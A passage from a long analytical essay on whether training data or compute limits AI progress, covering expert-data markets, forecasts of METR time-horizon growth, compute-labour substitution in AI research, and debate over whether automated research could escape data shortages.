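Depue proposes that developers inventory the data they have, predict what models will still do badly in 2030, and start collecting data now to address those weaknesses. They could license private archives, buy companies for their records, or persuade important firms to stop deleting files.

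A commenter on the essay replies that firms have good reason to refuse because their unrecorded know-how is part of their advantage over competitors. The commenter would prefer models that learn on the job inside each firm without passing the knowledge back to the developer. Mercor seems to expect some movement in that direction. According to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* ("The AI 'data factory' behind OpenAI and Anthropic"), the company forecasts that foundation model developers will provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, as more of its sales go to other businesses.

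### What a small budget share can mean

Data could be a major constraint even though it accounts for a modest share of spending. If good tasks were cheap and plentiful, a developer would buy them until another one added little, and the bill would stay small. But it would also stay small if a developer wanted ten times as many good tasks and nobody could make them.

Lack of money does not explain data's small share, at least at Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026. Data's share can also fall for a reason unrelated to supply. Mechanize cites Epoch AI's observation that the transcripts of models' attempts grow about fivefold a year. If that continued and the price of tasks stayed the same, the compute used on each task would also grow fivefold a year, and data's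 share would shrink even if good tasks were becoming more valuable.

Prices for tasks of the same quality would be more informative. If tasks are plentiful, a developer can double its order without paying more per task, but if suppliers cannot expand, a larger order brings higher prices, later delivery or worse tasks. Quality has to be held constant because a struggling supplier may keep its price and lower its standards, as McIntyre describes.

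Published prices are too scattered to show a trend, but 茄子 reports that Mercor's gross margin rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, while its sales grew several-fold. If demand were outrunning the supply of experts, the margin should have fallen, because experts could claim a growing share of what customers pay. The rise suggests that the supply of ordinary professional expertise can expand quickly. It is weak evidence about rare specialists, and the margin could also have risen because Mercor changed what it sells.

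Exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. This premium need not reflect scarcity, because a supplier that could otherwise sell the same environment to four or five customers would have to charge about that much to make up for the lost sales.

The other useful measure is how long new data takes to arrive, which can be compared with the wait for new compute. Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, while interviewees described data contracts in terms of payments per quarter, so a lab can probably get more spreadsheet tasks sooner than more chips. Data on skills that nobody has recorded may take much longer to collect. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and narrating their work. He told Transformer that it would take months to gather enough recordings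 to begin, that the first attempt at training on them would fail, and that researchers would then need more time to learn how to use them.

A developer could test directly whether data limits progress in two fields, such as spreadsheet work and defence against prompt injection, by offering twice the usual price for tasks while keeping the same acceptance standard. After three months, it would count the accepted tasks and train two models with equal compute, one with the extra tasks and one without. If the extra tasks barely improved the model, data was not the constraint in that field. If they helped a great deal but the higher price had brought in few of them, the field was short of data, and paying more could not quickly fix the shortage.

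## Evidence that compute sets the pace

Since 2019, AI agents have completed steadily longer tasks while developers have used steadily more compute. The main statistical argument for compute starts from these two trends. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses them to build a model in which halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of task length.

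### From more compute to longer tasks

Their measure of progress is the time horizon used by METR, an evaluation organisation. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. The time horizon of frontier models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

The first equation in the model links the time horizon to effective compute:

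time horizon = F(A × C)

C is training compute, A is the efficiency gain from better software, and F is an unknown function. The second equation describes how software improves:

dA/dt is proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is experiment compute. The constant λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate, and most of the adjustment takes only months.

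If training and experiment compute keep the same proportions, the growth rate of effective compute is then (1 + λ/β) times that of total research compute. Both the time horizon and compute grew at constant rates, so a 1% rise in effective compute must have lengthened the horizon by the same percentage throughout. Calling that percentage γ gives the main result:

growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of research compute

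Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these values, 1% more research compute lengthens the horizon by about 0.9%. Roughly half the gain comes directly from larger training runs and half from better software.

The second equation leaves out researchers. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore assumes automated researchers working with existing chips can't produce a surge of progress. They also tried including human staff, whose number at OpenAI grew about 1.6-fold a year. In that version, halving the growth of compute alone cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

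Data also has no separate term. Better data is part of A, so in the model it comes from experiments. That is reasonable for choosing better web pages, which takes many trial runs, but less reasonable for tasks that experts write.

### Testing the relationship within model families

To check that γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share training methods and nearly the same quality of data. The researchers measured the Llama models' time horizons on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated the other time horizons from benchmark scores. On logarithmic axes, a single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups they compared, over about four orders of magnitude of compute.

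The relationship flattened for the largest models, possibly because Llama models of every size trained on the same text, so the larger ones had more parameters but no more data. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the amount a compute-optimal run would need to reach the same loss, and the explained share rose to 95%. More compute lengthened the time horizon even without new text, but a shortage of data would produce the same flattening. Whitfill and colleagues do not regard the test as decisive because it covered only two model families.

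### How long a compute slowdown could delay progress

The forecast multiplies future compute growth by the ratio observed in the past:

future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

Whitfill and colleagues estimated future compute from OpenAI's September 2025 spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028. Models would then first complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they would do so seven years later than a simple extrapolation of the trend suggests.

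The delay is longer at 80% because models have further to go, so more of the remaining doublings happen after the slowdown. If compute growth fell to a third of its old rate, each doubling of the time horizon would take 21 months instead of 7, and a milestone six doublings after the slowdown began would arrive seven years late.

If the flattening among the largest models is real, the delays are even longer, with the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability growing from two years to seven. However, OpenAI has since raised its forecast of its cash spending, so its compute may grow quickly for longer than the scenario assumes.

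### The supply of compute in 2026

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. There was some evidence of a further slowdown, but it was not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists one sign of renewed growth, which is that the computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, Google's AI chips, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

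Training runs have grown twice as fast as chip sales. A developer could cover the gap for about 2.3 years by raising the final run's share of its research compute from a tenth, roughly OpenAI's share in 2024, to a half. But that would cut the share left for experiments from nine-tenths to a half.

Large orders of compute also take longer to arrive. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated the time needed at different levels of investment.

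| Investment in compute | What the developer must do | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $300 billion | Have new chip factories built | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to the wait. At the growth rate of the time, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer waits to delay this to about 2035. Construction has not visibly slowed so far. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single data centre doubled every seven months from August 2024 to June 2026.

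Hardware suppliers may cause the next delay. Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* reports that the five largest cloud companies have tripled their capital spending since 2024, to more than $750 billion a year. Makers of chips, servers and cooling equipment have raised theirs by only half. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, needs two to three years to build a factory, and the three main producers of high-bandwidth memory had already sold most of their 2026 output.

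Money could become a limit too. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the cloud companies' capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, after which they would need to borrow or draw on reserves to keep expanding.

### A shortage for users and a shortage for research

In March 2026, Anthropic began limiting access to its models at busy times, and OpenAI shut its video generator, Sora, to free computing power for other uses. In April, Microsoft's GitHub stopped accepting new subscribers for its coding assistant. The price of renting an H100, an Nvidia chip launched in 2022, had risen by about 30% since November, according to Hindustan Times.

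These events show a shortage of computing capacity for users, which is only weak evidence that a lack of compute was slowing research.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent far more on compute for research and internal work than on serving customers, even while it was turning some usage away. If it could have moved chips freely between the two, it must have valued the research at least as much as the lost sales. Extra research compute was therefore probably still useful, but the spending does not show whether extra data would have been more useful.

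Automation also creates a new demand for research compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute running internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. A developer that replaces human labour with AI labour therefore needs more compute even if it doesn't run more experiments.

### Why experiments could limit research

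Researchers often cannot tell whether an idea works until they train a model with it. If these experiments limit progress, adding even a huge number of researchers would speed it up only slightly, because they would be waiting for chips.

Economists describe how easily one input replaces another with the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, applies it to AI research:

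Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute for research and L is research labour, whether human or automated. The weight α is one half. The lower ρ is, the less easily compute and labour replace each other. With ρ = −1, the formula is the harmonic mean, as in the earlier example of partial substitution between compute and data. Whenever ρ is below zero, adding labour alone cannot raise the pace of progress above 2^(−1/ρ) times its starting value.

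The next table shows the pace of progress when compute stays at its starting level and labour grows.

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| −0.4 | 2.4× | 4.9× | 5.7× |
| −0.2 | 2.8× | 10× | 32× |
| 0 | 3.2× | 32× | No ceiling |

With ρ at −0.4 and 1,000 times the labour, compute is clearly the bottleneck, because doubling labour again raises the pace by only 4%, while doubling compute raises it by 91%.

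Epoch AI suggested a value near −0.4, based on a study of how labour and capital replace each other in American manufacturing. Davidson doubts that the figure applies to AI research. In such studies the ratio of labour to capital typically changes about twofold, whereas automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods are closer to zero, perhaps because firms gradually find ways to use whatever they have in abundance.

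Davidson adds that research needs experiments rather than compute itself. When software becomes twice as efficient, a developer can run twice as many experiments of the same capability on the same chips. Researchers could also learn more from small trials and end failing experiments early. He considers a ceiling below tenfold implausible and thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. In that range, compute would barely limit an acceleration at first but could stop it later. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year.

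Experiments that need less compute may not help if researchers need trials close to the size of the largest training runs. If those runs grow tenfold while research compute grows fivefold, a developer can run only half as many trials at a given fraction of full size. Henry Josephson's team at the University of Chicago reports that the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate, which supports this concern.

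Davidson replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world has enough compute to run has fallen over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is good evidence against the view that progress requires researchers and large experiments in fixed proportion. It is weaker evidence against a moderate bottleneck, because research staff grew over the same period and could have partly made up for the decline in experiments. Some measured algorithmic progress also came from better data, or from older algorithms whose advantage grew as training runs became larger.

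Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure substitution between compute and labour from companies' behaviour. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and examined how the ratio of research compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. From this they estimated the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ). Values above 1 mean that labour can readily replace compute, and zero means that the two must be used in fixed proportions.

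Treating all research compute as equivalent gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean there is no compute ceiling. Counting the number of near-frontier experiments instead gave −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume every company's research compute was always one-third of its training compute. Denain and Wu's figures for OpenAI suggest a much higher ratio. Using the wrong ratio could affect the result if the true ratio varied, but not if it stayed constant.

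Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, likewise call the evidence on compute mixed. They say the crucial unknown is whether experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If so, the available data suggests that software improvements alone could not produce an intelligence explosion (years of AI progress within months).

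### Inputs that grew together

Compute, data, staff and spending all grew over the same years, so the correlation between compute and time horizon cannot show which input mattered. The time horizon grew about 3.3-fold a year. Over part of that period, training compute grew about fivefold a year and training sets about 2.5-fold. A forecaster could therefore write either of these rules:

time horizon is proportional to compute^0.74

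time horizon is proportional to data^1.3

Both rules would fit steady past trends equally well, but their forecasts would differ greatly if one input slowed. If training sets stopped growing while compute kept growing, the time horizon would still double every seven months under the first rule but would stay constant under the second.

Staff growth could also set the pace of AI progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates that the number of employees at frontier developers grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Figures on data spending are too scarce for researchers to simply add data to the comparison and see which input best predicts progress.

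Cause and effect may also run in both directions. Better models attract customers and investors, whose money buys more compute. Compute would then rise alongside capability even if better data had caused the improvement.

The comparison within the Llama and Qwen families avoids much of this problem because compute varies while the training methods stay the same. It is evidence for the direct effect of larger training runs, which accounts for about half of the growth in time horizon on Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's figures. The other half is software progress, which they assume comes from experiment compute, but it could equally have come from additional researchers or better data.

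Company budgets also offer evidence. If a company buys its inputs in the cheapest combination, an input's share of spending equals the percentage gain in output from 1% more of that input. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses this rule to weigh labour and compute in research. Extending the rule to data would imply that 1% more compute raises output more than 1% more data does. But the rule assumes that a company can buy more of each input at the going price, so it would understate the value of any expert tasks or chips in short supply.

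### What a natural experiment would look like

A natural experiment would need an event that changed a developer's compute for reasons unrelated to its research, without changing its data or staff. American restrictions on chip exports to China don't meet these conditions. Epoch AI estimates that trade records are consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China illegally through Malaysia. Chinese developers can also learn from American models. Denain and Wu note Anthropic's claim that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges with Claude. A developer with less compute may therefore also have had better data than it could have made alone.

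Delayed data centres might be more informative. By one count, local opposition and lawsuits blocked or delayed $156 billion of American projects in 2025. A researcher could compare the progress of developers whose new capacity arrived late with that of developers whose capacity arrived on time, before and after the planned opening dates. If compute sets the pace, the delayed developers should fall behind several months later, even if they bought as much data and hired as many people as planned. But the comparison would include few companies, and some would rent chips elsewhere.

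The corresponding event for data would be a court ruling or cancelled licence that took a large dataset away from one developer without affecting its chips. If the developer's progress hardly changed, either the dataset was not a bottleneck or the developer had found a substitute.

Developers could learn more by running an experiment. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute for experiments. The test would cost less if AI agents supplied the labour, and even less if managers simply estimated how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, also recommend assigning compute budgets at random, along with tests that isolate the contribution of data.

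A combined test could randomly assign similar projects to four groups: one with its normal resources, one with twice the compute, one with twice the budget for new data, and one with both increases. Every group would keep the same number of researchers and be evaluated at the end on the same tasks, none of them used in training. Compute would be the tighter limit if extra data helped only the teams that also had extra compute, while data would be the tighter limit if extra compute helped only the teams that also had extra data.

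## Whether automated AI research would escape the data limit

If AI systems took over AI research, they might find ways for models to learn from far less data, which would make any data shortage temporary. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark writes that he now expects AI to automate the whole research process. Tom Davidson's September 2026 essay for Forethought makes the most detailed case that a lack of data would not stop the resulting acceleration, though he expects it to slow progress. His critics reply that most skills depend on experience that AI systems cannot get inside a data centre.

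### Davidson's argument by phase

Davidson divides future progress into three phases and considers how each kind of data shortage would affect each one. In the first, developers scale up current methods until AI systems match humans at AI research. In the second, a software intelligence explosion, those systems rapidly improve AI software while the supply of compute stays roughly constant. In the third, AI learns thousands of particular jobs across the economy.

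| Phase | Quantity | Quality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | Already reduces the gains from larger pretraining runs | Already reduces the gains from larger pretraining runs | Serious if skills learned through reinforcement learning transfer poorly |
| Software intelligence explosion | Not significant | Harder to improve above the level of human experts | New techniques arrive without human writing about them |
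| Wide deployment | Small, if AI learns as efficiently as people | Small, since people also learn from messy data | Missing at first, then collected quickly in competitive industries |

He accepts that data could significantly delay the first phase. AI research involves many kinds of work, and if practice on one kind does little to improve AI at the others, a developer might have to record its researchers' screens or build training tasks for most kinds. His argument that AI would escape the data limit therefore applies only after AI has learned to do research, which could take a long time.

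In his scheme, the second phase starts when a company's AI systems alone would make about as much progress as its human researchers alone. He guesses in a footnote to the Forethought essay that humans and AI together would by then supply about ten times as much research labour. If labour and experiment compute each account for half of software progress, software would improve about three times as fast (the square root of ten) and AI as a whole about twice as fast.

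Davidson does not expect the quantity of data to run short in this phase. Better software reduces the need for data as well as compute, and researchers can reuse one dataset in every experiment. Training on far more data would also take far more compute, which by assumption is not available. AI research has another advantage over other work because it happens inside the company. When a model does a research task badly, the developer can see what went wrong and write demonstrations or tests for that weakness.

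### Improving data beyond the level of human experts

The first slowdown Davidson describes is in data quality. He uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data that a developer can easily derive from human expertise or from things people have built. Examples include an expert's step-by-step demonstration of how to design an experiment and a task in which a model must rebuild a complex program written by engineers. So far, developers have only moved average quality closer to this ceiling, by filtering out poor pages or hiring better experts. OpenAI, for example, reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models for training.

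A developer that wants better data than this has to make it. The developer can have a model think about a problem for a long time, producing a better answer than the model could give quickly, and then train the next model on that answer. This uses scarce compute, whereas a human expert can often give a good demonstration straight away.

Progress would not stop at the ceiling, because people can often check an answer they could not have found. An expert can already write a task too hard for any human and still grade the attempts. Davidson adds that data has been approaching the ceiling for years in many fields, so if software progress has not slowed in those fields, the effect is probably small. That inference is fairly weak, because spending on expert data rose steeply over the same period and could have hidden the growing difficulty.

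### New techniques without a literature

The second slowdown, which Davidson calls a paradigm tax, comes from a lack of training data on new techniques. Current models can work with transformers because they were trained on millions of blog posts, tutorials, forum answers and programs that use them. If AI systems invented a replacement for the transformer, no such material would exist. Models might match human researchers on existing techniques but fall behind on new ones.

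A paper describing a new technique would help a model less than it would help a human, because models need many varied examples to learn a concept well. Models could write the missing tutorials, and thousands of copies could practise the technique in parallel, but this would take time and compute. A company could also avoid promising ideas that its models find hard to learn, but that would also slow progress. Forethought expects developers to solve the problem eventually by improving how efficiently models learn or how well they use synthetic data.

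A reader of the essay made a more basic objection, that good research depends on taste, which has to keep up as the field changes. A system that needs far more examples than a person may therefore be unable to sustain an acceleration until it learns about as efficiently as people do. Davidson thinks AI could match human researchers without this ability by making up for it with speed, numbers and constant checking, while people continued to do the work for which data is scarcest. If the reader is right, the explosion cannot be what produces efficient learning, because it requires efficient learning first.

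### Whether progress would still accelerate

Davidson argues that both slowdowns would lengthen every step of progress by about the same proportion. In Forethought's example, AI would take 4 months to go from human level to somewhat above it and 1 more month to reach superintelligence. With a data bottleneck, the two steps might take 6 months and 1.5 months, so the second would still be four times as fast as the first.

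The conclusion depends on the form of the delay. The next table adds different delays to a sequence in which each step would otherwise take half as long as the one before. All figures are in months.

| Effect of scarce data | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 15.5 |
| Every step takes 1.5 times as long | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 23.3 |
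| The multiplier starts at 1.5 and grows 1.5-fold per step | 12 | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 36.6 |
| The multiplier starts at 2 and doubles per step | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 80 |
| Every step needs 3 months of outside data collection | 11 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3.5 | 30.5 |

A constant multiplier leaves the acceleration intact, as Davidson says. A growing multiplier weakens it, and one that doubles at every step cancels it, because the difficulty of producing data then grows as fast as research speeds up. If a threefold delay began only at the second step, progress would appear to stall before speeding up again, with steps taking 8, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months.

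Davidson expects a constant multiplier because no step above the ceiling can draw on better human data, so each step loses the same help. But this only accounts for the loss of human data. Constructing data could still get harder from step to step, for instance if answers became more difficult to check or if new techniques moved further from anything in the human record. On the other hand, models that learn more efficiently would need fewer examples of each new technique, so the multiplier could shrink. Davidson also describes a more favourable possibility. If data has been getting harder to improve all along as it neared the ceiling, past trends already include that difficulty, and progress might speed up above the ceiling.

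The last row of the table is different because adding AI researchers cannot shorten three months of recording people at work, so the steps can never take less time than that. Davidson's second phase avoids this delay only if AI research needs little from outside the company. Reed disputes that condition, telling Transformer that AI research includes running enormous computing clusters and making the chips for them, and that much of the necessary knowledge exists only in people's heads.

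The first row is an assumption, because limited experiment compute could prevent any acceleration even with unlimited data. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* includes one estimate in which the returns to research fall below the level required for acceleration once compute limits are included.

### Counting data as software

Models of an intelligence explosion usually count data as part of software, so adding AI researchers to such a model also makes the data improve faster. Critics object that much past progress came from using text that already existed on the internet. More researchers could not have increased the amount of that text, and automated researchers will not find another source comparable to it.

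The usual reply is that researchers produce data when they build practice tasks, write demonstrations and find unused sources. Web text was also not designed to teach models how to work, so a well-planned curriculum might teach more with less data. Ryan Greenblatt similarly views selecting data as a form of research, though selection does not help with gaps in what the data covers. Forethought concedes that existing forecasts of an explosion, including Davidson's, are too aggressive if better data caused much of the measured software progress and improving data becomes much harder.

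The size of the error depends on two fractions. Let s be the share of software progress that came from better data, and d the share of those gains that would no longer be available. If the contributions add up, each step takes longer by this factor:

slowdown = 1 / (1 − s × d)

In Patel and Han's experiment, data supplied between about half and nine-tenths of the joint gain since 2019. If data's share is half, the explosion would take twice as long if automated researchers could replace none of the gains from data. If the share is nine-tenths, it would take 1.8 times as long if they could replace half of those gains, and more than five times as long if they could replace only a tenth. Davidson would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long. That is reasonable if automated researchers can replace about half of the lost gains, but too optimistic if they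 can replace only a tenth and data's share is as high as nine-tenths.

### Skills that require practice in the world

The strongest disagreement is about everything other than AI research. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues that AI becomes good at what it can practise, and that developers lack the data for it to practise most things. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Reed thinks isolated AI systems could raise their scores on every available test without getting better at the work the tests were supposed to represent.

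Programmers left behind the work itself, while people in most other occupations left descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from those to training AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, on chess commentary with no games. "There is no Github for closing a Series B," he writes, meaning that no public archive shows founders raising money the way GitHub shows programmers writing code. Learning more efficiently does not help when there are no relevant examples to learn from. He guesses that without the internet, AI developers would have needed tens of billions of hours of human labour to reach AI's current coding ability, and he thinks most other fields are in that position.

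Simulation is the obvious substitute, but Reed gives two reasons to doubt it. The first is that AI systems cannot tell whether they are improving at something they do not yet understand. Even in software, he notes, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test based on real programming problems. The second, which he calls more speculative, is the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea that some information comes into existence only when people make choices. A simulator cannot reproduce how customers will respond to a product they have not yet seen.

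This second reason applies best to markets, politics and war, where success depends on what other people decide to do. It applies less to surgery or plumbing, where the main difficulties are recording the work and physical skill. A developer might also need only a modest amount of real feedback to correct a simulation that is mostly right. Reed has not shown how much feedback is needed, and the timing depends on that amount.

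Patel reaches a similar conclusion from the way companies train models now. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he says that developers need very large numbers of expert demonstrations in every field and skill, and that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts. In the earlier *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argued that developers would have little reason to build in so many skills one at a time if they were close to a system that learned like a person. But a company can sell those skills today, so buying the data makes sense even if the company expects a better learner in a few years.

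A system that replaces researchers would also have to work on one project for months, but the public record mostly contains finished results. Published papers leave out failed experiments, colleagues' criticism and decisions to change direction. A model trained on them can learn what a good experiment looks like but may not learn how researchers get from one experiment to the next. Synthetic data is unlikely to solve this problem, because models cannot write realistic records of projects they cannot yet complete.

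Developers might not need such records if skill at short tasks carries over to long ones. Metr's measurements give this some support, because the length of software tasks that models can complete kept doubling through 2025. But in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel cites a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that models may do worse on inputs longer than those they trained on. Patel admits that he may be reading too much into the remark.

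### What the mathematical results of 2026 show

In 2026, AI solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. No human had shown how to solve them, so this is good evidence that AI can go beyond human examples when answers can be checked, and it supports Davidson's claim that AI can exceed the quality of human data. Correct proofs that no person could find are also new training data of better than human quality.

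AI results in mathematics do not show that AI can do the same where data is missing, because mathematicians have written down a great deal of their work and a system can try a proof thousands of times using only compute. The results also do not show that models learn more efficiently, since the systems could have needed an enormous amount of practice.

Patel distinguishes between tasks that are verifiable and tasks that are "grindable", and says mathematics is both. A task is verifiable if someone can tell whether an attempt succeeded, and grindable if a model can make many attempts from the same starting point. Buying something online is easy to verify, but Amazon will not let a thousand copies of a model practise on its checkout page. He thinks such limits on practice help to explain why, by mid-2026, models had learned computer use more slowly than coding. Developers can get around these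 limits by having models practise on a copy of the website.

An election or a court case has a clear result in the end, but it may take years, and nobody can rerun it with one decision changed to see whether that decision mattered. AI research falls between these cases and mathematics. Programs and benchmark scores are easy to check, and researchers can repeat small experiments, but it may take months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice.

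### How much less data people need

Whether AI can learn from scarce experience depends on its sample efficiency, or how little data it needs to learn a skill. *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million words by adulthood. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens, roughly 165,000 times that number.

One objection is that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining. Patel answers that the human genome holds only about 3 gigabytes, far too little to store a frontier model's parameters, so most learning must happen during a person's life. Another objection is that people also learn from sight and touch. He replies that people who are blind or deaf receive much less sensory input but are just as intelligent.

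Larger models would not close the gap. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, a compute-optimal model that became infinitely large could reach the same loss with less data by this factor:

data saving = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

The corrected constants give a saving of about 7-fold, and Patel's figure is about 10-fold. Neither is close to 165,000-fold, so he concludes that people learn in a fundamentally more efficient way.

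Davidson is hopeful about the same gap, because the human brain proves that much more efficient learning is possible. Forethought lists several routes to it, including new training algorithms and better in-context learning, in which a model learns a skill from material in its current session without changing its parameters. Davidson admits that nobody knows how much training efficiency has improved so far.

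Patel describes two further ideas. In self-distillation, a developer trains the original model to make the predictions it would make after a long work session, so that it permanently retains what it learned. In what he calls dreaming, a model builds a simulation of its situation and practises in it. EfficientZero, a game-playing system, would probably beat a human novice after each had played an unfamiliar Atari game for two hours, because it plays dozens of imagined games for every real step. An office is much harder to simulate than an Atari game, and Patel regards dreaming as speculative.

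### Whether a learning method transfers

The central dispute is whether a very efficient learning method that automated researchers found by experimenting on digital tasks would also work on physical and institutional tasks. Davidson thinks it very likely would. He distinguishes a trained model from the method that trained it. A network trained on chess is useless at Go, but the same method can also produce a good Go player.

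DeepMind reported that AlphaZero, a single algorithm given only the rules of each game, reached superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours (summary reproduced in Fabius Maximus' *Machines take another big step to superintelligence*, 2017). *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* describes a newer algorithm that was used with fixed settings on more than 150 tasks, from simple control problems to *Minecraft*. These results show that the same learning method can work on very different tasks. However, all the tasks were simulated, and the systems could practise as much as the developers' computers allowed. The results do not show that the method would work where practice is slow and success is hard to judge.

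The second comparison is with human evolution. Natural selection shaped the brain for survival on the savanna, and people now use it for string theory. Davidson argues that AI companies are better placed than evolution because they can measure transfer and deliberately improve it. The comparison proves that a general and efficient learner can exist, but it doesn't show that researchers could find one using only digital tasks. Evolution tested brains in the physical world, among other people, and the ability then carried over to abstract work. AI companies need ability to transfer the other way, from abstract work to the physical and social world. Reed makes the related point that researchers cannot compare two general learning methods without a varied set of real problems to try them on.

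His critics prefer the example of self-driving cars. Transformer cites Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's argument that these cars followed a path similar to AlphaZero's but took decades, because safety limited how fast each version could learn on the road. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes progress in AI methods from the slower processes of building and adopting applications. The history of self-driving cars shows that real-world testing can limit the speed of progress when mistakes are dangerous. It is weaker evidence about how much data an efficient learner would need, because the cars learned much less efficiently than a teenager, who learns to drive in about 20 hours.

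Recent work has reduced the need for human demonstrations in driving. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from Xiaomi's electric car division, describes a system that learned by trial and error in as many as 196,608 simulated worlds at once. A camera-based version scored 95.3 on a standard planning test, compared with 94.8 for the human drivers. Xiaomi also ran the underlying driving policy on a small fleet in real traffic. The simulator still depended on recordings of real roads for its starting scenes and destinations. In a controlled comparison, a model trained to imitate the simulated driver scored slightly lower than one trained to imitate people (93.6 against 93.9), but adding trips to varied destinations raised its score to 94.4. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapts a driving system to a new city by having it practice on a simulated map.

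For driving, then, simulation can replace demonstrations of the skill but not yet observations of the world. Driving also suits simulation, since engineers know the physics of a car and can define a collision. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, doubts that simulation is enough in general. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* summarises his view that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator, so a system has to keep learning from the world itself.

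In a small experiment, Octave Gaspard (2026) tested whether a learning method itself transfers to new games. In *GREMLIN*, he trained one neural network, the teacher, to train others. He developed the teacher on sixteen artificial games with randomly generated rules, then used it to train new agents from scratch. On four generated games that he had held back, the agents closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN, a standard algorithm designed by people. On six games made by people, they always did better than agents with an untrained teacher, but closed only 19% to 65% of the gap between those agents and DQN.

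So the method transferred, but it lost much of its advantage on tasks unlike those it was developed on. Gaspard ran the training only once, with less than a hundredth of the experience that DeepMind had used for a similar method, so a larger effort could do much better. All the tests were also simulated. A stronger test would be to develop a method entirely on digital tasks and then measure how many hours of real experience a robot using it needs to learn an unfamiliar job.

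### Whether firms would share their data

Even an efficient learner needs some experience of each job. Forethought proposes that 1,000 people in every occupation record their screens and wear cameras. In four months, they would produce over 300 years of experience per occupation. Foody counts more than 800 American occupations, so covering them all would take more than 800,000 people.

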